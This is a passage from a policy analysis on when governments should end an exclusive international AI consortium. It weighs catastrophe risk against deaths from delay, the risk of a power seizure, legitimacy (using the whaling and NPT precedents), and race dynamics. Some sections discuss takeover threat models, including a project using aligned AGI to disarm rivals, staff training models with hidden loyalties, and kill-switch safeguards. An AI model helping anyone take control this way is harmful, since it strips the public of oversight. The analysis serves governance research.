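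The researchers' mean estimate is three times their median because a minority gave very high estimates. A government that trusted all the researchers equally would have to use the mean to calculate its expected loss, so it could not dismiss that minority as outliers.

### What opening would add

None of these figures measures the added risk of opening now instead of waiting until the next review. Most describe the present race between companies. Some of that danger would remain under exclusivity, and some might be gone by the time of a vote if researchers had made progress on alignment. Many of the estimates cover decades, whereas the vote covers one review period. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction this century and that opening in a particular year would add a tenth of a percentage point to that risk.

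The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to estimating the risk that opening would add. It made separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The medians for 2100 differ by eight percentage points. That difference doesn't measure the effect of opening, because a consortium might make rapid progress by itself and open development might be slow. Until somebody designs a consortium in detail, any estimate of that effect would be largely guesswork.

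Critics of a consortium doubt that it could control superintelligence any better than the developers it replaced, so they object to any computing limit that exempts it. If the limit is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, it isn't safe for the consortium either. If the critics were entirely right, opening development early would add almost no risk, and exclusivity would have its disadvantages without any benefit.

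The objection is strongest where the alignment methods themselves fail, because they would fail for the consortium too, and the consortium would probably be the first to build a system strong enough to expose the problem. Exclusivity would then help only if the consortium stopped before building such a system and outsiders would have gone ahead. The objection is much weaker for risks from carelessness and misuse. The consortium could take its time, vet its users and keep its models to itself, while opening development would add developers who might cut corners and customers who might want to make weapons.

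If the consortium is going to build superintelligence anyway, much of the risk added by opening development comes from people misusing or neglecting methods that work. Yet the proposed exit conditions focus on whether the methods work. That evidence is essential for deciding whether the consortium should continue, but it may be less useful to governments judging how opening would change the risk.

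### How much a catastrophe would cost

L depends heavily on whether we count people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so L cannot be larger than what those people would lose. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years of life each. For the eight billion people alive today, that comes to about 320 billion years.

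That is an enormous loss, but governments can compare it with ordinary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping development closed for a year takes the equivalent of two weeks of life from each living person. Two weeks is about 1/1,040 of forty years, so by the break-even rule governments should accept an added risk of up to about 0.1 percentage points to avoid the wait. Bostrom noted that L would be larger if people now alive might live long enough to benefit from technology that greatly extended their lives. But waiting would then do more harm too, because some of them would die before the technology arrived. He returned to that trade-off with explicit models in 2026.

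An impersonal view also counts possible future people, who could be very numerous. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, 1% of it is worth as much as ten million years. He therefore argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

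Dividing the risk by the delay gives the added risk that this valuation would tolerate:

0.01 / 10,000,000 years = 0.000000001 per year.

The break-even risk of opening early is one in a billion for each year of delay avoided, or three in a billion for a three-year review period. If waiting carried no risk, governments would need 99.9999999% confidence to open a year early. No panel could honestly report such a figure, because the chance of a basic mistake in its reasoning would be far higher than one in a billion.

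Bostrom's valuation makes the loss from delay so small that governments should choose whichever option carries the lower total risk, which won't always be staying closed. If covert projects or the consortium's own research made staying closed riskier than opening by even a few chances in a billion, then by the same valuation they should open at once.

The two views also differ over which catastrophes deserve the most attention. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. On that view, an engineered disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be far less than a tenth as bad as extinction, provided civilisation recovered. On a person-affecting view, it would be about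 a tenth as bad, so a government that held this view should worry relatively more about misuse.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but still thinks that valuations like Bostrom's are far too high. The paper examines a later claim of Bostrom's, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that humanity could last another billion years on Earth. But to last that long, humanity would have to survive the risks of every century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need to keep its risk of extinction down to about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15–20%.

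*High risk, low reward* puts the point in a simple model. Let every century of human existence have the same value v, and let every century carry the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, or five years. Governments should therefore accept up to 0.2 percentage points of added risk to avoid losing one year, which is two million times Bostrom's figure. Oddly, this means that someone who expects future centuries to be more dangerous should value surviving this one less.

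The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. The table shows what one percentage point is worth under several assumptions. The middle three rows follow from Thorstad's models.

| Assumption | Value of one percentage point less risk | Tolerable added risk per year lost |
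|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count, with 40 years left each | 0.4 years | 1 in 40 |
| 20% risk in every century | 5 years | 1 in 500 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | About 800 years | 1 in 80,000 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.01% | About 8,000 years | 1 in 800,000 |
| Bostrom's future of a billion years or more | Over 10 million years | Less than 1 in 1 billion |

Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a time of perils weak. Sagan, for example, hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither he nor his followers explain why wisdom should reduce the risk so much, so soon. But Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. That is a large omission for a decision about AI, because people who think superintelligence could kill everyone usually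 also think an aligned one could prevent other catastrophes. His objection therefore has less force here than it would against spending on asteroid defence. However, opening would give many people access to powerful AI, so anyone who relies on a single authority to make the future safe has to explain how one would emerge afterwards.

His other main objection is that people who estimate the future's value often assume humanity will fill whatever space it has, even though birth rates are falling. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If those people lived 80 years each, the loss from extinction would be only about six to nine times as large on an impersonal view as on a person-affecting one. Projections over several centuries are uncertain, and technology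 could change how many children people have, but the huge populations in Bostrom's estimates are at least as speculative.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that nobody should be certain that the risk will stay high, and that even a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk keeps the expected value of survival vast. For example, someone who gives Bostrom's row in the table a 1% chance and the constant 20% risk a 99% chance should value one percentage point at about 100,000 years, which means tolerating an added risk of one in ten million per year. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* likewise complains that academic critics such as Thorstad neglect uncertainty about which model is right.

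The same reasoning applies to ethics. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Future Matters, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people who doubt that possible future lives matter should still give those lives some weight, because they could be wrong. There could be so many such lives that even a small weight makes extinction much worse.

Thorstad's critics are right that uncertainty doesn't justify using only the lowest estimate. But when people average over models like this, the model with the biggest numbers nearly always determines the result, even if hardly anyone believes it. Somebody could propose a future a million times longer than Bostrom's, give it a one in a thousand chance of being right, and tighten the threshold again. Some philosophers refuse to let small chances of enormous value dominate a decision, and a government that had to justify its threshold to voters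 might well agree.

Governments don't have to settle this dispute to reject weak evidence. Every row of the table counts a year of exclusive development as a full year of human existence lost. People would still live through that year, so this overstates the loss unless outside developers would have made the year more than twice as good. If the loss were instead the two weeks per person assumed earlier, and waiting carried no risk, even a government that cared only about people now alive would need about 99.9% confidence before opening development. It could therefore reject an assurance of 95%. If waiting took years of life from people rather than weeks, 95% might be enough.

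## The cost of staying closed while exclusivity holds

Each year that development stayed closed would shorten people's lives by weeks or by years, depending on what outside developers would have done for them. Exclusivity would also leave one organisation in sole control of the most powerful AI, and someone might use that position to seize power and keep it. Exclusivity would have both drawbacks even if every state obeyed the ban.

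### Deaths that opening could prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of humanity. He thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The patient might die during surgery, but refusing it is dangerous too.

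If L is the death of everyone alive and every death counts equally, one year's deaths amount to 0.76% of L. Keeping development closed for a year could cause at most that many deaths, and only if outside developers would have prevented every death and nobody prevented any under exclusivity. Some people would still die in accidents and murders however good medicine became. Under exclusivity, the consortium could cure diseases, and hospitals and drug companies could use narrow AI that the ban didn't cover. Bostrom's analogy of a patient choosing whether to have surgery might not fit this decision, because the consortium might be developing AI whichever way governments vote on opening development.

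The relevant loss is therefore the difference between what open development would deliver and what people would get anyway. If AI would prevent 30% of today's deaths after opening, and the consortium and narrow AI would prevent 20% without it, opening would prevent an additional 10%. A year of staying closed would then result in 6.2 million more deaths, or about 0.08% of L. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

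| Share of deaths that only opening would prevent | Lives lost per closed year | Loss as a share of L |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.76% |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.076% |
| A hundredth | 620,000 | 0.0076% |

If governments count only deaths, then by the break-even rule the last column also shows the largest added risk they should accept to avoid a closed year. Even at the ceiling, that risk is less than one percentage point. In the middle row, a three-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.23 percentage points.

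Counting lives treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to that of a child, and most people who die are old. If the people AI saved lived ten more years on average, and extinction took 40 years from everyone, the middle row would fall to about 0.02%. Bostrom, however, assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. The 90-year-old would then lose as much as the child by dying too soon, and L would grow correspondingly, so counting lives would be about right.

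Deaths are only part of the loss, since people also want better health, more money and more free time. If opening would make a year 10% better for everyone than the same year under exclusivity, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year by staying closed. That is 0.25% of the 40 years they would lose to extinction, and more than three times the loss in the middle row. If opening would make the year only 1% better, the loss would be 0.025%. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, but a government that counted only deaths could set D much too low.

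### What people would get without opening

A monopolist has less reason to serve customers well. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and that a single project would lack this incentive. As a partial remedy, it suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. But the project could withdraw this permission at any time, whereas companies with rivals have to keep their customers to survive.

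Customers can already lose access to AI models quickly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. Those customers could turn to other companies, but under exclusivity nobody else could lawfully train a comparable model.

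A consortium might, however, deliver some benefits sooner. Forethought's plan for an international project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity, and the right to trade in AI products. A hospital in a poor country might get a better model under those terms than it would under open competition.

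Governments could also shrink the gap by narrowing the ban. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a monopoly on only those training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research or designing pathogens. Companies could still build large models for cancer screening, forecasting or policy advice, so people would lose less by waiting. But somebody might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. Inspectors would also have to decide when a model's help with AI research became too useful, and a reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could draw a clear line there. Forethought thinks the benefits could justify a little more danger. In the break-even rule, a narrower ban lowers D but may raise the chance of catastrophe during the closed years.

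### Slow institutions

Some researchers doubt that better AI would produce these benefits quickly, whoever built it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which AI transforms society is limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's abilities improve. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which classes AI with electricity and the internet. Bostrom expects far more from superintelligence, but he agrees that AI just short of superintelligence would probably not lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients around the world.

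How much harm a year's delay would do depends on why the institutions are slow. If every drug takes eight years to test, opening in 2035 would bring new drugs in 2043, and opening in 2036 would bring them in 2044. The people whom those drugs would have saved in 2043 would die, so the eight years of testing postpone the loss but do not reduce it.

The result is different if drugs are already queuing for trials. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and the consortium and narrow AI have already designed 500, more drug designers would mostly make the queue longer. Opening would help only if outsiders designed better drugs than those already waiting, or found ways to speed up the trials. Otherwise, D would be small, and governments could save more lives by expanding trials than by opening development.

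Kapoor and colleagues want to do roughly that. They start from the bottleneck and ask whether simulations or different regulation could speed up testing. If reform sped up testing during the closed years, more people would benefit from the consortium's discoveries. But a new drug from an outside developer would also reach patients sooner, so reform could make the gap either larger or smaller.

Medical progress that didn't depend on opening would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A consortium that wanted more time for alignment research would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on medicine first.

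### Who would bear the delay

A five-year delay matters little to a healthy 20-year-old, who will probably outlive it, but it takes away the whole benefit for someone with four years to live. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. They have less to lose from a catastrophe, and the old and ill have less time to wait for better odds. He adds that delay looks even worse on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off.

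Bostrom argues that people in poor countries can't wait longer than people in rich ones. They are younger, but they still have fewer years left on average, because life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. It is less clear that opening development would help them. A company that cured a disease might charge more than most of the world could pay, while a consortium might give the cure away.

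Bostrom rejects the view that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and that governments should therefore worry more about the young, who would lose most in a catastrophe. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. He concedes that old people might prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects this to be roughly offset by young people who might prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake.

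The people with the most to lose from waiting might have little say in the decision. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's note, nine founding members, all rich democracies, would hold 67% of the equity that determines votes. The note acknowledges that so small a group is unjust to most of the world's population, but says a broader one is probably not feasible.

### How one project could take permanent control

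People who attempt a coup usually need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that AGI might make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger and might increase it, because an aligned system would also obey people who wanted to take over.

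*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whom its AI should ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AI then improves AI fast enough, the project gains a huge lead over everybody else. It could automate nearly all of the economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop them from developing superintelligence. It could still hand power back, but only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative, and it depends on AI progress being very fast and needing little from outside the project.

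They think a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could watch it and take it over. Outsiders would have less power over a consortium, because the states best able to threaten it or cut off its supply of chips might all be members. A consortium with the members it needs to enforce a ban could therefore be very hard to stop.

The threat might come from a member state, which could seize the data centres on its territory. Forethought's draft would put half of the project's data centres in the United States. The threat might also come from a government faction that got to use the strongest systems before anyone else knew what they could do, or from staff who trained a model to serve them secretly. Forethought argued in a 2024 note that a single project would make such hidden loyalties harder to detect, since fewer independent experts could expose them, and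 that no rival would have systems of similar strength. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for crises including internal power grabs, theft of its models and threats of military action.

Secrecy would make all of this easier, because a consortium with good reasons to hide its methods from thieves could end up hiding them from its overseers too. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

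Forethought's draft is designed so that a seizure would require several governments. All nine founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed, each would also hold an encrypted part of every model, and unlocking a model would take six members. MacAskill and Hadshar support such arrangements with a simple calculation. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

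That calculation treats the leaders as independent, but authoritarian politics can spread from one country to another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian wave in which each leader has a 60% chance of wanting autocracy, and that without a wave each leader's chance is just under 16%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four want autocracy rises to about 1.3%, roughly eight times what it would be if they were independent. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note made the related objection that democracies under a single world authority could become one polity with a single point of failure.

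The safeguards also have to keep working after the project succeeds. In a 2024 note, Forethought asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and found no existing plan nearly robust enough. Its best guess, held with great uncertainty, was that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. In a 2026 note, it tentatively favoured an international project, partly because several governments could restrain the United States. The notes cover different options, but in both Forethought treats concentrated power as a main reason to hesitate.

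### Would open competition be worse?

Restrictions on AI could help an authoritarian government even if nobody seized the consortium. Inspectors would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. Bostrom (2026) worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They argue that on that course a private company would probably build superintelligence and, if it was aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also point out that governments already conduct surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. They suggest limiting any new powers and putting several countries in charge of them.

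Their reply works better for the halt they propose than for an exclusive consortium. Under a halt, nobody has superintelligence, so nobody can use it to take over. A consortium would be trying to build it, and whoever controlled the consortium would control the result. A consortium with superintelligence might well be safer than a single company with it, because several governments would be watching. But that doesn't make it safer than opening development, which could leave several developers with systems of similar strength.

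Scher and colleagues could still be right about opening if one developer soon pulled far ahead of the rest. Opening would then replace one monopoly with another, probably less accountable one. Governments might prevent this by licensing several developers and watching for a large lead, or by opening only when several developers were close to the consortium's level. D depends on how much more likely a seizure is in a closed year than in an open one.

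### What the risk of seizure adds

Part of the case for waiting is that governments can always open development later. A lasting seizure of power would remove that option, because whoever had taken control could cancel the next review. Such a seizure therefore belongs on both sides of the comparison, along with the other irreversible losses.

No one has a reliable estimate of the chance that somebody seizes lasting control, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose that this chance is 0.2% for each closed year, that opening reduces it to zero, and that such a seizure is half as bad as extinction. The expected loss is then 0.1% of L per closed year, which is more than the 0.076% from forgone medical benefits. Together they make D about 0.18% of L. Governments could count seizure in the risk of staying closed instead of in D, but including it in both would count the same harm twice.

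The chance after opening is unlikely to be zero, and it makes a large difference.

| Yearly chance of seizure after opening | Loss from seizure risk per closed year | Total D, including deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% of L | 0.18% of L |
| 0.15% | 0.025% of L | 0.10% of L |
| 0.5% | −0.15% of L | −0.07% of L |

In the bottom row, D is negative because exclusivity prevents more harm from seizures than it causes through lost medical benefits. Governments should then open only if that would make the other catastrophes less likely. But the first column should include only danger that another closed year would avoid, not merely postpone.

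The danger would also change over time. At a constant 0.2% a year, the cumulative chance of a seizure would reach about 2% after ten years of staying closed and nearly 6% after thirty. But the annual chance might start lower, while the consortium's systems were little better than everyone else's, and rise as its lead grew. The figure for D that governments used at the first review could be badly out of date by the third.

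Bostrom also fears that governments might keep extending a temporary pause until it became permanent in practice. The consortium's staff and shareholders would benefit from that. If staying closed for a year carried a 5% chance of adding ten more years that nobody would otherwise have chosen, the expected delay would rise from one year to a year and a half, and the loss from deaths would rise from 0.076% to 0.11% of L.

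Whether a lasting seizure of power would be half as bad as extinction depends on who takes control and whose interests count. People can live tolerable lives under a dictator, so the figure may be too high on a person-affecting view. It is easier to defend on an impersonal view, because permanent rule by a small group could spoil a large part of the future.

This matters a great deal to people who value the far future. If counting future people makes L 1,000 times larger, the loss from a year's preventable deaths shrinks to 0.000076% of L, but the loss from the risk of seizure stays at 0.1% because the harm from a seizure grows with L. The one-in-a-billion limit from Bostrom's 2003 valuation was based only on the delay. If a closed year carries even this small chance of a lasting seizure, and opening removes that chance, governments should accept an added risk of up to one in a thousand to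 avoid the closed year.

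## Loss of legitimacy and defection from the arrangement

Exclusivity protects people only while states obey the ban, and some might not. Defection means breaking the ban, either covertly or by openly leaving the agreement. If enough states defected, people would still live with the drawbacks of exclusivity but get little protection from it. States are more likely to defect if they stop believing that the consortium has a right to restrict them, and if the equipment they need becomes cheap and easy to hide.

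### What makes a global institution legitimate

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. Under this definition, a legitimate institution's officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people subject to those rules have a reason to comply even when they dislike a particular rule.

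An institution's legitimacy, or its right to rule, is different from its popularity, because people can be wrong about whether it has that right. A consortium would need both, because governments act on what they believe and could stop obeying a consortium that deserved obedience.

A treaty can be legal without being legitimate. It is legal if states consent to it through the proper process, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that a tyranny's consent can't confer legitimacy the tyranny itself lacks, and that a weak state's consent is hardly voluntary if staying out would harm it too much. The second point applies to AI because Scher and colleagues suggest that economic sanctions could bring reluctant states into their agreement, and they expect the coalition to suppress dangerous AI work in any state that stays out. A small country that signed under those conditions would be legally bound,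 but its signature would be weak evidence that it accepted the ban.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a more demanding test. An institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, must provide benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative, and must roughly follow its stated goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals. An institution that fails one condition may still be legitimate, especially if the alternatives are grim, but its claim to legitimacy is weaker.

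### Exit conditions that seem out of reach

Governments would justify an exclusive programme as a temporary measure until advanced AI could be built safely. If it became clear that no evidence of alignment would ever satisfy them, their conduct would no longer match that justification, and the consortium would lack integrity. States that had accepted the ban as temporary could fairly say that they had never agreed to a permanent one. The ban's benefits would also become a weaker defence of it, because ending exclusive development becomes a better alternative as alignment methods improve.

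The condition may remain unmet simply because alignment is very hard. A consortium that said so and published its evidence would not be breaking a promise. But outsiders might struggle to tell honest difficulty from bad faith, because the consortium would keep much of its research secret to prevent theft. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders in this position to the buyer of a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic look at it. Outsiders will probably assume bad faith.

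### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Under the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, members agreed to keep the ban under review and, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits, though they did not promise to adopt any.

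In July 1990 the International Whaling Commission rejected a proposal by Japan, Norway and Iceland to end the whaling ban, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Meanwhile, its scientists developed a procedure for calculating catch limits if the ban ended. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) notes that the commission endorsed this procedure in 1994 but has never used it, because members first wanted a scheme of inspection and observation. In 1995 the commission reaffirmed that the procedure could not be used until the whole scheme was in force. By 2007 the negotiations had reached an impasse. Changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep the ban in place indefinitely.

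Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the commission had never properly considered modifying the moratorium, though it was legally obliged to do so by 1990. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) adds that in 2018 the other members rejected Japan's proposal for states with different views on whaling to coexist in the commission. Japan said it would still use the commission's procedure to calculate its catch limits.

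The evidence that an exit condition drove Japan out is mixed. The 1990 vote weakens the claim that members never considered a change. The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a campaign group, argues that Japan had its own reasons for giving up research whaling, including cost. Japan's record was also poor, since it had kept whaling under an exemption for science, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the aims of its Antarctic programme didn't justify the number of whales it took. Norway objected to the moratorium at the outset, so the ban never bound it and a broken promise can't explain its whaling.

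The moratorium remains popular with the commission's members. In 2024 they backed a resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, a draft resolution that offered a path back to commercial whaling never came to a vote, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. Japan no longer has a vote, and the majority's support doesn't settle its complaint, because a majority can favor a rule even if it has broken a promise to the minority.

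The ban has also helped whales a great deal despite the defectors. Whalers killed 14,810 whales in 1980 and 706 in 1991, according to EBSCO. The comparison with AI fails here, because killing a few hundred whales a year leaves most whales alive, whereas one defector that lost control of superintelligence could kill everybody. Biologists can also count whales, and the commission could cut its quotas after a bad season. The AI case looks easier in another way. Some members oppose killing whales however many there are, so no evidence about stocks would persuade them, while many governments would probably want advanced AI if they thought it was safe.

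### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a commitment to negotiate disarmament. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. In the same package, they called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, systematic cuts in nuclear arsenals, and a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Review conferences have followed roughly every five years.

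| Review conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreement on 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No substantive agreement |
| 2010 | Agreement on a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement; deadlock over the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement; Russia objected to text about a nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No agreement; deadlock over Iran |

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three NPT review conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. Governments disagree about who was to blame in 2026. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, pointed to the conduct of Israel and the United States when he spoke to Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*. According to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, members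 were still divided six months later over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which are the three parts of the original bargain.

Most of the 1995 promises remain unfulfilled. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, and there is no treaty on bomb material and no Middle East zone. The United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than they had in 1995, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. Until the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995, its other members could press for disarmament by threatening to let it lapse. A state asked to accept an AI ban of unlimited length might be wary of giving up similar leverage.

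Even so, few states have defected from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but fear for its security explains that better than anger at slow disarmament. In 2017, 122 states showed their frustration lawfully by voting to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A treaty can evidently lose much of its moral authority and still keep most of its members, as long as complying serves their interests. In this case it usually does, because a country without nuclear weapons is usually safer if its neighbours don't have them either.

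An AI consortium couldn't count on the patience that non-nuclear states have shown under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that give up nuclear weapons can still use nuclear power, but giving up advanced AI may also mean losing medicines and industries that the consortium doesn't provide. The nuclear powers promised to work towards giving up their own weapons and never offered to let everybody else build them, whereas an AI consortium would hold out the prospect of opening development to others. Producing bomb material still takes a large and conspicuous industrial effort more than half a century after the treaty took effect, while building a given AI system gets cheaper every year.

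### How better algorithms weaken a ban

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training because developers need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips for the same result. If the computation required keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall 243-fold in five years, and a covert project that would need 10,000 chips today would then need about 41 to finish in the same time.

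Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the agreement would allow. The table shows how long 16 chips would take to reach two levels of capability if the threefold trend continued.

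| Years from now | Capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | Capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 5 | 1 week | 20 years |
| 10 | 45 minutes | 1 month |

The bottom row extends the trend too far to be trusted, and progress might slow long before then. But the table shows that a fixed limit on chips could protect people for a decade or for hardly any time, depending on how much computation a dangerous system would take today, which nobody knows.

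Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. They would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If such rules slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hardware needed would fall about eightfold in five years instead of 243-fold.

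Research is harder to police than computation, since a small team with a new idea is much less visible than a data centre. Restricting it also makes the arrangement less legitimate, because it limits what scientists may study and publish. Under an exclusive consortium, unlike a complete halt, approved researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a single leak could give a covert project several years of progress.

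### When a state would rather race

A state that could build a forbidden system might still choose not to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to examine that choice. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but racing gives its rival a speed advantage.

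The model has four main variables. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set to 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what building superintelligence would take. If the winner builds it safely, the loser gets 1 − W. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

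Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with 15% probability, and that one that wins after pausing never does. They base the 15% on surveys of researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and an older survey reported a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad ones. None of these figures compares racing with pausing, so 15% is a reasonable assumption, not a measurement. The assumption that pausing carries no risk favors pausing even more.

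Let x be the risk from racing and q the probability that a state would lose if both paused. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W/x)(1 − e^(−x/σ))q − 1.

If its rival races, it does better by pausing only when

C ≥ ((1 − x)W/x)(e^(x/σ) − 1)q − 1.

For two equally capable states, with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and x at 15%, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A catastrophe must therefore be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good for a mutual pause to last. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four strategic situations. The last column gives an example of each at the same values of W, σ and x.

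| Situation | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly | Equal states, C = 1 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Equal states, C = 5 |
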